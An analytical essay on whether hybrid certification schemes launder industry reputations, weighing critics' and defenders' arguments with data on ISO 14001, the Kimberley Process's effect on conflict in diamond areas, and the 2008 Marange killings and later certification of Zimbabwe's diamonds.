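# Do hybrid certification schemes launder industry reputations? Conflict diamonds, private security and AI safety pledges

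## The schemes, the charge and the replies

In a hybrid certification regime, governments, companies and usually civil society groups together run a scheme that certifies goods or admits firms against a shared standard. The best known is the Kimberley Process, under which governments certify that rough diamonds did not finance rebel wars. Another, the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), admits private security companies. Critics accuse such schemes of reputation laundering, which means improving the reputation of firms or goods without a matching change in conduct. Defenders reply that the schemes improve the worst conduct in an industry, often where no law was doing so. Critics now also accuse AI companies of safety-washing, which means using pledges to governments, internal policies or research to look safer than their conduct warrants.

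Most of these schemes date from the 1990s or later. Campaign groups had spent years exposing sweatshops, deforestation and corruption, governments had mostly not legislated, and some of the larger groups began to write codes of conduct with the companies they had been attacking. MSI Integrity, a research group that began in a Harvard Law School clinic, published *Not Fit-for-Purpose* in 2020. The report covers 40 of the international schemes that followed, though not Kimberley. Together the 40 involved more than 50 governments and over 10,000 companies. Each has a governing body with several kinds of member, a standard that applies across borders, and some way of assuring outsiders that members keep to it. Among the schemes that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, nearly all had seats for both industry and civil society, 40% had seats for governments, and 13% for the people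 whom the industry affects. Thrall (2021) describes a wider class, in which firms take on extra self-regulation with support from public bodies, and reports more than 400 new initiatives in twenty years.

### What a scheme vouches for

"Certified goods", "certified firm", "member" and "signatory" can all sound like the same compliment, but each rests on a different act.

When a government certifies a parcel of rough diamonds under Kimberley rules, it vouches for the stones, and a buyer learns nothing about the trader who owns them. *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, by the Belgian research institute IPIS and several partner groups, objects that the rules require no independent audit of companies.

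ISO 14001, the most widely adopted voluntary environmental scheme, is a management standard that certifies a firm or one of its sites. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) reports that it had 250,000 participating facilities in 155 countries by 2010. Certification requires a third-party audit by a body that is neither the firm nor the scheme, though the firm often pays for it. The auditor looks at how the site manages its environmental affairs. This is useful information, but a well-managed site can still emit a great deal.

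A firm can become a member of an association before anyone has checked it. The World Wildlife Fund set up the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil with Unilever, the supermarket chain Sainsbury's and palm oil producers. When Potoski and Prakash wrote, the Roundtable did not require its members to hold its certificate. Girl Scouts of the USA joined and advertised its membership, which caused controversy because members did not have to be certified.

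A pledge is a promise about future conduct that a firm signs and a government or campaign group receives. Some pledges come with no entry test, no auditor and no power to expel signatories. A safety framework, which is closely related, is an AI company's published set of rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses.

These acts cannot be neatly ranked from strong to weak. A buyer can learn more from an association that inspects its members without warning than from a shipment certificate based on assurances from an overworked customs office. The danger is that a buyer sees a member's logo and assumes an auditor has checked that member.

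### The charge

Money launderers pass dirty cash through a respectable business to hide where it came from. In the charge of reputation laundering, the certification scheme plays the part of that business. The charge is that firms gain more credit from the scheme than their change in conduct warrants. A scheme that brings modest credit for modest change does not launder reputations. Neither does one that identifies firms that already behaved well, because their good name is accurate even if the scheme changed nothing about them. The problem is unearned credit, which is the gap between how good an audience believes certified firms or goods to be and how good they are.

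Firms can receive credit for joining a scheme in forms other than praise. One is a contract, since the US car industry requires its first- and second-tier suppliers to adopt ISO 14001. Another is fewer inspections. Potoski and Prakash cite a study of 33/50, a voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other firms, even though the programme had promised participants no special treatment. Credit can also be only the avoidance of a penalty, as when investors pay nothing extra for a chemical company's membership but mark down a company that stays out.

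People who make the charge often treat three complaints as one. One is that the label is empty, meaning that firms sign up, their conduct stays the same, and the scheme either does not check or does not act on what it finds. MSI Integrity found many procedures that would allow this. Most of the schemes it reviewed required no unannounced audits or spot checks. Only half of those that monitored compliance published their reports online, and of the 18 that could discipline members, 11 listed those they had suspended or expelled. These findings show that an empty label could easily go unnoticed, but not what the members did.

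A label can also be accurate but have a scope gap, meaning that it covers less than its audience thinks. More than three-quarters of the schemes in MSI Integrity's database had "sustainable", "fair", "equitable" or "responsible" in their name or mission. Yet of eight prominent supply-chain schemes that MSI Integrity read closely, only one required members to pay a living wage by a fixed date. Kimberley's critics make the same point. Its rules define a conflict diamond as a rough diamond that rebel movements or their allies use to finance war against a legitimate government, but IPIS complains that the certificate widely serves as a general ethical seal. Better auditing does not close a scope gap, because an auditor can confirm that a narrow standard has been met without correcting what buyers think it covers.

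The remaining complaint is that a scheme makes an industry's problems look taken care of, which reduces the pressure on legislators to pass binding rules. Potoski and Prakash call this preemption, and give as an example the voluntary climate programmes that George W. Bush's administration set up in place of mandatory rules. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the effect in experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes by firms dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter environmental regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, which is a problem for defenders, who tend to count full membership as a success. However, the experiments did not test whether reduced support for regulation among voters or officials causes particular bills to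 fail.

### The replies

The most common defence of these schemes is that they raise the baseline, the lowest standard of conduct that is normal in an industry. The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from voluntary environmental programmes, which ask firms to do more than the law requires and may be sponsored by governments, industries or campaign groups. Potoski and Prakash report modest improvements at ISO 14001 facilities in the United States, Japan, Turkey, Israel and India. Their own study of about 3,700 American facilities, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), also found evidence that joining improved compliance with the law. India's Green Rating Project best fits the baseline defence, since pollution control improved at the largest and dirtiest pulp and paper mills but not at the cleanest. Other programmes failed, including the American ski industry's Sustainable Slopes,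 where researchers found no discernible effect on environmental performance.

A second defence is that a standard gives critics something to hold a firm to, though it may do little at first. Bennett Freeman led the process that produced the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, a scheme for oil and mining companies, and co-founded the Global Network Initiative, which covers internet companies. Replying to MSI Integrity in the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*, he described such schemes as no more than a first baseline for holding companies accountable. Criticism from environmental groups led the American forest industry to tighten its Sustainable Forestry Initiative, though the groups remained unsatisfied. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) extends the argument to law, where regulators and courts, it argues,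 often use voluntary standards as reference points when they judge what conduct is reasonable. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes and has an interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible. It works only if outsiders can see what members do, and critics cannot test a firm's promise if the scheme keeps its findings confidential.

Another reply is that the realistic alternative was no regulation. Freeman says the schemes were meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act. MSI Integrity partly agrees, since it also describes the schemes as a compromise between no regulation and mandatory regulation, and wants law alongside them. They disagree about whether the alternative stays fixed once a scheme exists. If a scheme reduces the demand for law, the absence of law is partly a result of the scheme and cannot also be its excuse. *Private Politics and Public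 Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models firms, activists and a regulator, and the answer in that model depends on the regulator. The possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. Where no active regulator exists, however, boycotts and the self-regulation they provoke leave activists better off.

A scheme can raise the baseline, help its critics make their case and fill a real void, yet still leave a scope gap, with buyers thinking it covers more than it does. Freeman concedes this about the Global Network Initiative, which he helped create. People think it protects free expression and privacy online in general, but it assesses only how companies respond to government demands for censorship and surveillance.

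### Why each side expects what it does

A label can stop reflecting what an organisation does without anybody lying. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations adopt so many formal structures that seem to have little to do with their work. They observed that society comes to treat certain offices, programmes and procedures as marks of a responsible organisation. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, and with it money and protection, whether or not the structures do any good. But general rules fit badly with particular jobs, and close inspection would expose the misfit. So organisations keep the formal structure, let the work go on much as before, and inspect as little as they can, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. For example, a No Smoking sign protects a building's owner against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces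 it.

On this account, accrediting agencies, boards and government offices help sustain decoupling by accepting credentials at face value, because a settled relationship is more comfortable than an inspection. Decoupling should also be worst where outsiders cannot judge the product. Meyer and Rowan remark that a customer can examine a car, but that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. A diamond's past is harder still to examine. Critics of certification who borrow the theory tend to leave out that Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are bad for society. They also tend to leave out the argument that people who have publicly committed to a structure may work quietly to make it succeed, and that the confidence the ceremony creates is "in no way fraudulent".

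Economists focus on which firms join. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) identify two dangers in a scheme that cannot punish anyone. Weak firms may join to disguise their record (adverse selection), and firms of any kind may slacken once they have joined (moral hazard). Membership then works as a "smoke screen", because a common code removes the differences in how firms would otherwise respond to public pressure, which would help outsiders tell good firms from bad. The code also serves as insurance, since a member can argue after an accident that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox contrast this account with a more hopeful one, which expects peer shaming, new professional norms and the exchange of good methods to take the place of penalties. They tested both on Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, and concluded that self-regulation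 is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions.

Potoski and Prakash start from the same facts but reach a more favourable view in their theory of green clubs, which draws on the economics of shared goods. Some firms would pay to behave better if customers, lenders or regulators rewarded them, and some of these groups would do so if they knew which firms deserved it. A scheme makes this exchange possible. Its good name is a club good, meaning that outsiders cannot use it and one member's use does not diminish another's. A member's main expense is meeting the standard. Whether the exchange works depends on how demanding the standard is and on what Potoski and Prakash call swords, namely external audits, disclosure and sanctions. However, a demanding club attracts few members and may attract only firms that needed no improvement. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, treat this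 tension between recruiting members and upholding standards as inherent in all clubs.

A made-up example shows how close the two economic stories are. A label is worth 10 to any firm that carries it, and meeting the standard costs a sound firm 1, a middling firm 8 and a bad firm 15. If auditors catch every cheat, the sound firm joins, the bad firm stays away, and the middling firm joins and reforms, which accounts for all of the improvement. Without auditors, all three firms join, but the middling and bad firms spend nothing on the standard, and the label still brings each of them 10 as long as the audience doesn't notice.

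So the optimistic and pessimistic theories differ more about how much outsiders can see than about how firms behave. The evidence on what outsiders can see leans towards the pessimists. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compared more than 400 programmes worldwide, found that some had far better rules than others and that outsiders have trouble telling which.

### A worked example

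Most real schemes fall between perfect auditing and no auditing. Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms, 400 sound and 600 unsound. A scheme admits 360 sound firms and, because its checks are imperfect, 360 unsound ones, so half of its members are sound. Over the next few years, membership leads 90 of the unsound members to reform.

| | Firms | Sound at the start | Sound after the reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
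| Members | 720 | 360 (50%) | 450 (62.5%) |
| Non-members | 280 | 40 (14.3%) | 40 (14.3%) |
| Whole industry | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 490 (49%) |

A defender can point out that 90 firms behave better and that a buyer who picks a member at random now finds a sound one 62.5% of the time, compared with 40% for a random pick from the industry before the scheme. A critic can reply that a buyer who takes the label to mean that 90% of members are sound gives them 27.5 points of unearned credit. Both are right, because a scheme can improve how firms behave and also lead buyers to overestimate how many members are sound.

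After the reforms, the share of sound firms is 48.2 points higher among members than among non-members, but 35.7 of those points were already there when the scheme opened. Those points are a selection effect, meaning a difference that existed before firms joined and that the scheme did not cause. Potoski and Prakash also distinguish between sorting firms and changing them, and warn that change is much harder to establish because nobody observes what members would have done otherwise. This is a reason for care with the finding in Prakash and Potoski's *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that ISO 14001 members on average pollute less and comply better. Such an average is evidence of a scheme's effect only to the extent that the analysis has removed the differences that existed before firms joined.

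A count of firms can also hide displacement, in which harm moves from certified places or firms to uncertified ones instead of ending. If the 90 reformed firms gave up their dirtiest contracts and the 240 unsound outsiders took them, every number in the table would stay the same.

The table doesn't show whether the scheme was worth having, because that depends on what would have happened without it. If nothing else would have happened, the scheme gained 90 sound firms. But suppose it stopped a law that would have reformed 300 firms. The industry then has 490 sound firms instead of 700. If the law might have failed anyway, the break-even point is a 30% chance of passage, since 30% of 300 is 90. Anyone who thinks the chance was higher should side with the critic. This assumes that the scheme rules out the law. If it only makes the law somewhat less likely, the defender's case is stronger.

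### Four questions

What does the scheme check? The answer has to name what is inspected (a parcel, a site, a management system, a promise), who inspects it, and what happens when the inspector finds a fault. This is usually the easiest question to answer, because the rules are often public even when the findings are not.

Judging what credit members gain from a scheme takes evidence about what buyers think a certificate covers, which contracts depend on membership, and whether regulators visit members less often. Good evidence of this kind is surprisingly scarce, given how much of the laundering charge depends on it.

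Useful evidence of what conduct changed covers the same firms or places before and after they joined a scheme. It also covers uncertified ones, in case the harm has only moved.

Any judgment of a scheme depends on what it is compared with. The alternative might have been an embargo for a diamond scheme, a clause in a government contract for a security company, and a statute or only the company's own word for an AI company. People who agree on every fact about a scheme can still disagree about what governments would have done without it.

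## Kimberley certificates and rebel wars

Among hybrid certification schemes, the Kimberley Process has perhaps the best claim to have raised minimum standards. In the 1990s, rebels in several African countries funded wars by selling diamonds to foreign dealers, who neither knew nor asked who had mined them. The scheme aimed to keep those rebels out of the legal market, and economists have since measured whether fighting fell where such diamonds are found.

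### How diamonds paid for armies

Large companies dig most diamonds out of deep rock with heavy machinery. But rivers have washed some diamonds out of the rock and scattered them over wide areas, often only a few inches or feet below the surface. One person with simple tools can dig up these alluvial diamonds, so an armed group that holds a river valley can run a mine at little cost. The stones are easy to hide and hard to trace. Once a dealer has mixed stones from several places, no expert can tell them apart by origin, according to Smillie (2005), *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds*. Smillie took part in the Kimberley talks for the Canadian campaign group Partnership Africa Canada.

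In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA had fought the government since 1975 with South African and American help. The United States gave it $15 million to $50 million a year between 1986 and 1991. That support ended with the Cold War, and UNITA turned to diamonds. Grant (2012), in *The Kimberley Process at ten*, puts its diamond revenue from 1992 to 1994 at $600 million to $700 million a year, which helped it buy heavy weapons. In Sierra Leone, where the war lasted almost eleven years and killed 75,000 people, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) earned an estimated $125 million a year from diamonds at its peak. Grant argues that diamonds caused neither war but allowed both to continue.

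The UN Security Council tried to cut off this income before Kimberley existed. In June 1998 it banned trade in Angolan diamonds that lacked a certificate from Angola's government, and in July 2000 it put similar sanctions on Sierra Leone. Smugglers took the stones to a country whose diamonds needed no papers. During the 1990s, Belgian customs had recorded billions of dollars' worth of diamonds from Liberia, and others from Gambia and Rwanda, two countries that Smillie lists as having no diamonds of their own.

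### From campaign to agreement

The British campaign group Global Witness published a report on UNITA's diamond sales in December 1998, and Partnership Africa Canada published one on Sierra Leone in January 2000. The industry had mostly ignored the problem until then, but it was unusually vulnerable. The mining company De Beers dominated supply, as much as 90% of the world's rough diamonds passed through Antwerp, and both De Beers and the Antwerp trade depended on shoppers who saw diamonds as a token of love. The industry feared a boycott even though the campaigners never called for one, which they knew would hurt hundreds of thousands of innocent miners and polishers.

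In May 2000 South Africa's government invited other governments, diamond companies and campaigners to a meeting in Kimberley. After about a dozen more meetings, they adopted the certification scheme in Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002, to start in January 2003.

The campaigners had wanted a binding agreement with independent monitoring, and got neither. Any government could block a decision, reviewers could visit a country only if its government agreed, and the scheme had no staff or budget. Smillie writes that the campaigners accepted this reluctantly, on the private condition that monitoring and statistics would improve.

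The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined a draft of the Kimberley scheme in *International Trade* (2002) and concluded that it lacked the controls needed to give reasonable assurance that the scheme would work. The State Department replied that the GAO had overlooked the political achievement, and that better controls would have to wait until after the launch.

### What happens to a parcel

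Each country in the Kimberley scheme writes the rules into its own law, with penalties for breaking them. The scheme is not a treaty, and no government signed it. Almost every serious participant had to pass new laws, according to Smillie. The European Union did so in *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), which includes the scheme's founding text as an annex.

Governments must keep conflict diamonds out of their exports, which requires laws covering the route from the mine to the border. But the founding text only recommends the most obvious measures, such as licensing every digger and making buyers keep daily records. *The Key to Kimberley*, a set of seven case studies published in 2004 by Partnership Africa Canada (later renamed IMPACT), observed that most of the early effort had gone into shipments between countries, although a certificate is also an assurance about what happened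 before export. Control before export is the scheme's weakest point, because an official at an export office can weigh and value a bag of river diamonds but cannot see who dug them up.

The exporter brings the parcel to a government office. Officials check it, seal it in a tamper-resistant container and issue a numbered, forgery-resistant certificate. The certificate records the weight, the value in dollars, the exporter and the importer. It gives the country of origin only if all the stones come from the same country, so a mixed parcel can travel without a stated origin. EU officials may open every container or only those they select using a risk analysis. The importing country must refuse any parcel without a valid certificate, and it confirms to the exporting country when a parcel has arrived.

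Governments certify shipments, not companies, so within each country the industry relies on its own system of warranties. Each seller states on the invoice that the stones are not conflict diamonds, based on personal knowledge or a supplier's written word. The EU recognizes a traders' association only if its members have an independent auditor check these records and the association expels serious offenders. EU officials may then accept a member's signed declaration as proof that stones entered the EU lawfully. But joining is voluntary, and the auditor checks invoices rather than the stones themselves. The government certificate covers only rough diamonds, so it stops at the cutting factory and jewelry buyers never see it.

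The scheme gets its force from a ban on trade with non-members. If a government stays out, its traders cannot deal in rough diamonds with any member country, and almost every country that mines or trades them is a member. The ban also closes the gap that had defeated the UN sanctions. In 1999, a smuggler who carried Angolan stones to a neighbouring country needed no certificate there. From 2003, smugglers needed one almost everywhere, though a corrupt or careless official could still provide it.

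Participants also publish trade figures every quarter and production figures twice a year. Anyone comparing them can see when a country exports more than it could have mined or bought. The Republic of the Congo reported large exports despite having no known diamond mines and no recorded imports. After a review visit, the other participants removed it in 2004 and readmitted it in 2007.

Such visits became routine only after the launch. In October 2003 the participants agreed on voluntary peer reviews by teams of three governments, one industry representative and one campaigner. As more countries volunteered, refusing became awkward, and by mid-2005 every participant had asked for a visit. The scheme was therefore stricter in practice than the text its critics had read in 2002. Under the founding text, however, reports of compliance missions go on a restricted part of the scheme's website,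 and everyone involved is asked to keep compliance matters confidential.

Border officials have caught some illegal parcels. Grant reports that half the participants had recorded at least one breach by 2006, and that the EU seized stones worth about $1.5 million between 2003 and 2006. In 2006 alone, certified exports were worth about $35.7 billion. The tiny share seized could mean that few conflict diamonds remained, or that smugglers had learned to get certificates before shipping their stones.

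### Where the fighting fell

Seizures and certificates cannot show whether the scheme made war less likely. *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* (Binzel, Fehr and Link, 2024) is the most direct attempt to find out. It divides Africa into 10,128 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and uses a database of armed conflict to record whether each square had at least one battle in each year from 1997 to 2013.

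Binzel and colleagues used geology to identify squares with river diamonds, rather than maps of actual mines, which would have been misleading because war can open or close a mine and nobody counts small diggings reliably. They count a square as a diamond square if a river runs through it within 600 kilometres downstream of rock that could hold diamonds. Many of the 689 diamond squares may have no diggers at all, so the team regards its estimates as a lower bound.

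Binzel and colleagues compare diamond squares with all other squares, before and after the scheme began, in both member and non-member countries. Comparing members with non-members would have risked selection bias, because governments chose whether to join. The table gives the share of squares with a battle in an average year.

| Years | Diamond squares | Other squares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
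| 1997–2000 | 8.6% | 3.6% | 5.0 points |
| 2002–2005 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 0.7 points |
| 2006–2009 | 2.9% | 3.3% | −0.4 points |
| 2010–2013 | 4.1% | 5.1% | −1.0 points |

Before the scheme, battles took place in about 59 of the 689 diamond squares in a typical year. In 2002–2005, the figure was about 26. Diamond areas had been more than twice as violent as the rest of Africa but became slightly less violent than the rest.

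In the main estimate, the scheme reduced the chance of a battle in a diamond square by 5.5 percentage points in 2002–2005, by 6.5 in 2006–2009 and by 7.2 in 2010–2013. The estimated reduction grew in the last period even though battles became more common in diamond areas after 2009, because, as the table shows, they increased even more elsewhere.

Countries differ in many ways besides their diamonds, so Binzel and colleagues also compared diamond squares only with other squares in the same country and year. This removes the effect of anything that affects a whole country equally, such as an election or a recession. The estimated effect is then smaller, at 4.5 points in the first period, 3.7 in the second and 2.9 in the third. It now shrinks over time instead of growing, which makes their word "permanent" seem a little strong. A second conflict database, which leaves out the smallest conflicts,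 gives a fall of 5.1 points in the first period instead of 5.5.

Their comparison with gold is the most persuasive check. People dig river gold in much the same way as river diamonds, often in equally poor and remote places, but Kimberley does not cover gold. In the 4,405 squares suited to gold, battles followed the same trend as elsewhere, before and after the scheme. If some general change, such as better policing of remote areas, had reduced fighting around small mines, it should have reduced fighting around gold too. The result also counts against the possibility that rebels who lost their diamond income moved to gold fields in large numbers, which should have increased fighting there.

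### The wars that ended first

The timing is harder to explain because the scheme formally began in January 2003, after Sierra Leone's war had ended in January 2002 and Angola's in April 2002.

Binzel and colleagues count 2002 as the scheme's first year because participants agreed in March that countries able to issue certificates should do so at once, and the others by June. But Sierra Leone's war was over by then. The EU adopted its regulation only on 20 December, and left most of the import and export controls suspended until a common starting date. Smillie, who admires the scheme, calls even the first half of 2003 "very uneven". The estimated effect for 2002 alone is already 4.2 points, and border checks can hardly explain much of that because most of them did not exist yet.

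Smillie answers that the talks alone helped cut off diamond supplies to both rebel armies. This is possible, because dealers who expected new rules may have become more careful. Rebels can also lose money on the diamonds they still sell, if buyers demand a discount for the risk. A former De Beers manager recalled that some rough diamonds fell in price in Antwerp once the scheme had made rebel goods harder to sell, but this is one person's recollection and concerns a later period than the talks.

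UNITA's defeat has more obvious causes. Grant writes that it lost much of its diamond territory to government troops in 1998, and its diamond income fell from about $700 million in 1997 to $300 million the next year. UN sanctions then made selling harder, and by 2001 that income had fallen to $50 million. Meanwhile, the government was buying arms with oil money, and UNITA had switched from guerrilla tactics to conventional battles that it could not win. The war ended less than two months after government forces killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi.

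Comparing squares within a country does not fully solve this problem. Armies had fought over the diamond fields in particular, so peace from any cause would have reduced battles most there. Binzel and colleagues ran a better test by leaving out Angola and Sierra Leone, and found reductions of 2.8 points in 2002–2005, 4.0 in 2006–2009 and 4.5 in 2010–2013. So about half of the first estimate came from the two countries whose wars were ending anyway. Without those countries, the separate estimates for 2002 and 2003 are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

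All these estimates also depend on their starting point, the single year 2001, when fighting in diamond squares was high compared with the years just before. Measured from the 1997–2000 average instead, the published figures imply a main effect of about 4.4 points in 2002–2005, not 5.5. Without Angola and Sierra Leone, the fall is about 1.0 point in the first period, 2.2 in the second and 2.7 in the third. With comparisons inside each country, it is about 2.7, 1.9 and 1.1. Binzel and colleagues do not test these smaller differences separately, so some may be noise. They also report no estimate that both omits the two countries and compares squares within countries, which would have been the hardest test.

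An effect of one to three points is therefore easier to defend than one of five and a half. The smaller effect would still be a good result for a scheme with no staff, since battles occurred in only 8.6% of diamond squares even in the bad years. The effect also seems to grow after 2003 outside Angola and Sierra Leone, which fits with rules that took effect gradually. The scheme probably did more to make new diamond wars harder to fund than to end the old ones.

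Earlier researchers disagreed about whether the scheme had any effect on conflict. Binzel and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Heffernan, which compared diamond countries with statistical stand-ins built from other countries and found less conflict in the diamond countries. They also cite a 2017 study by Berman and colleagues that found no substantial effect. The second study's focus on industrial mines weakens it as evidence against the scheme, because rebels had mostly funded themselves with river diamonds.

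Mitchell (2012), who had carried out country audits for the scheme, argues in *A more formal engagement* that the scheme's power to stop rebels remained "largely untested" because the wars that inspired it were over before it began. The only test by then came in 2005, when participants banned exports from rebel-held northern Côte d'Ivoire. The ban had no apparent effect on the trade, because dealers moved the stones through informal networks and could get them certified elsewhere.

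The Central African Republic, a participant from the start, was a second test of the scheme. After a violent coup in 2013 and widespread reports that rebels were funding themselves with diamonds, the other participants imposed an embargo on its exports, as IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic* recounts. They eased it between 2015 and 2019 and have since lifted it. Ten years of certificates had not kept diamond money from rebels there, though the scheme did give other countries a quick way to close the legal market to the country's diamonds.

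These two failures are consistent with the statistical result, which is an average over hundreds of places, but they suggest that the scheme works best where a government already controls its diamond fields. Binzel and colleagues argue that strict enforcement in Sierra Leone may matter less than whether the government can somehow keep rebels out of the formal trade.

### What happened to the trade

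The scheme is meant to make trade easier for members and harder for countries at war. Borsky and Leiter (2022), in *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, found both effects. Two countries trade more rough diamonds when both belong to the scheme, whether they are small traders or big hubs and whether the exporter is poor or rich. War reduces a country's diamond exports, and the scheme increases that reduction.

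The Kimberley scheme's main reward, access to buyers, goes to countries. Companies benefit too, although nobody has certified them. Mitchell notes that large firms used the scheme to manage public perceptions of their links to conflict diamonds.

The second result is good evidence that buyers turned away from countries at war, but weaker evidence that rebels lost income. Trade statistics cover only what officials record. If a smuggler takes a stone from a country at war to a peaceful neighbour and has it certified there, the first country's recorded exports fall but the rebels still get paid. Borsky and Leiter's 2021 working paper described the result as a reduction in "potential conflict diamonds". The published abstract refers only to diamonds from countries with internal conflicts, which is more accurate.

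Legal diamond exports grew quickly in the two countries that had suffered most. Sierra Leone's rose from $26 million in 2001 to $126 million in 2004, and Angola's rose from about 5 million carats in 2002 to 9.5 million in 2006. Grant attributes most of Sierra Leone's increase to the end of the war, but also credits the scheme with bringing more of the trade through government offices. As much as 90% of the country's diamonds had bypassed those offices in the decade before the war.

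Mitchell considers this the scheme's real success. The scheme forced exports through a point where governments could tax them, and poor states coming out of a war need the money. It did much less to prove where a stone came from. Mitchell describes Angolan diamonds receiving certificates in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Sierra Leonean ones in Liberia. Angola and Sierra Leone mainly lose tax this way, but it also means that a genuine certificate may give a buyer the wrong origin.

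### From 15% to 1%

Supporters often sum up the scheme with two figures that are not measurements, saying that conflict diamonds fell from as much as 15% of the world trade to less than 1%.

The 15% figure is the highest of the estimates GAO reported in 2002, which put conflict diamonds at about 3% to 15% of the rough diamond trade by value. Estimators had often relied on the past production capacity of rebel-held areas, and GAO warned that nobody could establish the true extent of a criminal trade. Some industry experts thought the highest figure included ordinary smuggling. Smillie later used it with the qualifier "as much as", which is easy to drop when repeating the figure.

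The rebels' income gives a rough check on the 15% figure. At their peaks, UNITA earned $700 million and the RUF $125 million, together about 10% of the value of the world's rough diamonds in 2000, which a trade journal put at $7.86 billion. Including rebels in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the middlemen's mark-up would raise that share, so 15% is conceivable for the worst years. But by 2001 UNITA was earning $50 million. Even if the RUF was still at its peak, the two together came to only about 2%. On these figures, most of the fall took place before anyone had issued a Kimberley certificate.

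The 1% figure is harder to trace. Beevor (2024), in *A blunt tool for a delicate task*, writes that the scheme has "reportedly" reduced the share, and notes that diamond industry sources are among those crediting it. IPIS writes that conflict diamonds "allegedly" account for less than 1% of the trade. The figure may well be right. With the big rebel armies gone, few diamonds would meet the definition whether or not the certificates worked.

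That definition covers only diamonds that pay for rebellions. Beevor calls it a product of its time, and it did describe UNITA and the RUF well, but it leaves out the much larger trade in stones that people steal, smuggle or sell to avoid tax. Partnership Africa Canada's *The Kimberley Process*, written a few months before the launch, called conflict diamonds a small proportion of the trade and put illicit diamonds at as much as 20% of the annual world total. It argued that smuggling on this scale had given the rebels their opportunity. A country could therefore have almost no conflict diamonds and still have the smuggling routes that a future rebel army would need.

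The definition also leaves out violence by governments. The figure of less than 1% would not change if soldiers took over a diamond field and killed the people digging there, as happened at Marange in Zimbabwe.

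## Kimberley certificates and violence by governments

The strongest case for the laundering charge comes from Marange, a district in eastern Zimbabwe. The army killed diamond diggers there in 2008, and in 2011 the Kimberley participants agreed that Marange diamonds could carry certificates.

### The army takes the fields

After diamonds were discovered at Marange in June 2006, the ruling party, ZANU-PF, declared the fields open to anyone who wanted to dig. That November the government sent in police to stop illegal mining. Human Rights Watch's *Diamonds in the Rough* (2009) describes how officers exploited the trade instead, and cites a policeman who recalled orders to shoot miners on sight.

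On 27 October 2008 the army began Operation Hakudzokwi, which means "No Return". For three weeks soldiers fired on miners at work and on people in their villages. Human Rights Watch estimates that they killed more than 200 people. Between 1 and 12 November the hospital morgue in the nearby city of Mutare received 107 bodies from Marange, many with visible bullet wounds, and the hospital later had to turn away trucks carrying more. Soldiers then organised digging syndicates and forced villagers, including children, to work in them. Commanders rotated brigades through the fields so that key units could share the income. Zimbabwe was nearly bankrupt, and ZANU-PF, which had just agreed to share power with the opposition, needed the army's loyalty.

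In June 2009 Zimbabwe's deputy mining minister told a Kimberley meeting in Namibia that security forces had killed nobody, the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported. More than 100 interviews and the morgue's count make the denial very hard to believe.

Yet none of these stones were conflict diamonds, because the killers were soldiers of a recognised government and there was no rebellion. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the abuses had not taken place in an armed conflict, but asked the Kimberley participants to classify the stones as conflict diamonds because the abuses were as serious as those the scheme was meant to prevent.

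### From suspension to approval

The participants could act against Zimbabwe without changing the definition, because the scheme also requires each country to control its trade from the mine to the border. A review mission found abuses by the armed forces, pervasive smuggling and a failure to meet the minimum requirements, and recommended suspending Zimbabwe. According to Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos*, the participants instead proposed a "joint work plan" at Swakopmund, Namibia, in November 2009. Zimbabwe would withdraw its troops in phases, with no deadline, and a monitor would examine and certify every shipment from Marange. Until then nobody could legally export the field's diamonds.

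The monitor was Abbey Chikane, a South African and former chair of the Kimberley Process. On 25 May 2010 he met Farai Maguwu, who ran a local research centre and belonged to the scheme's civil society coalition. Maguwu briefed him on the abuses and the smuggling. Two days later police and intelligence officers raided the centre. Police beat and detained Maguwu's relatives, and he gave himself up on 3 June. His lawyers said the police meant to charge him with publishing falsehoods to Chikane.

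That same month, Chikane recommended certifying Marange diamonds, saying that Zimbabwe had met the basic requirements. A community leader told Human Rights Watch that soldiers still controlled perhaps more than 95% of the fields, and a senior official at the mines ministry believed that smugglers took as much as 60% of the diamonds. Both figures are guesses, but if either is roughly right, the fields were not under proper control.

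The participants stayed deadlocked for most of the following year. On 23 June 2011 the scheme's chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, authorised exports on his own, with no monitoring for human rights abuses. Civil society groups walked out. According to Human Rights Watch (2011), the United States, the European Union, Canada and Israel objected that he had ignored the consensus rule. The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry in the scheme, urged its members to avoid Marange diamonds until governments agreed.

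In Kinshasa on 1 November 2011, governments agreed that two companies, Mbada and Marange Resources, could export diamonds immediately and that others could follow after monitors had checked them. Monitors cleared a third company, Anjin, on 17 November, according to Kimberley Process records of Zimbabwe's annual report. The companies had to share data from each mine, and local campaigners kept their access to the fields. The World Diamond Council (2011) called the agreement "a real milestone" and thanked the EU for proposing it.

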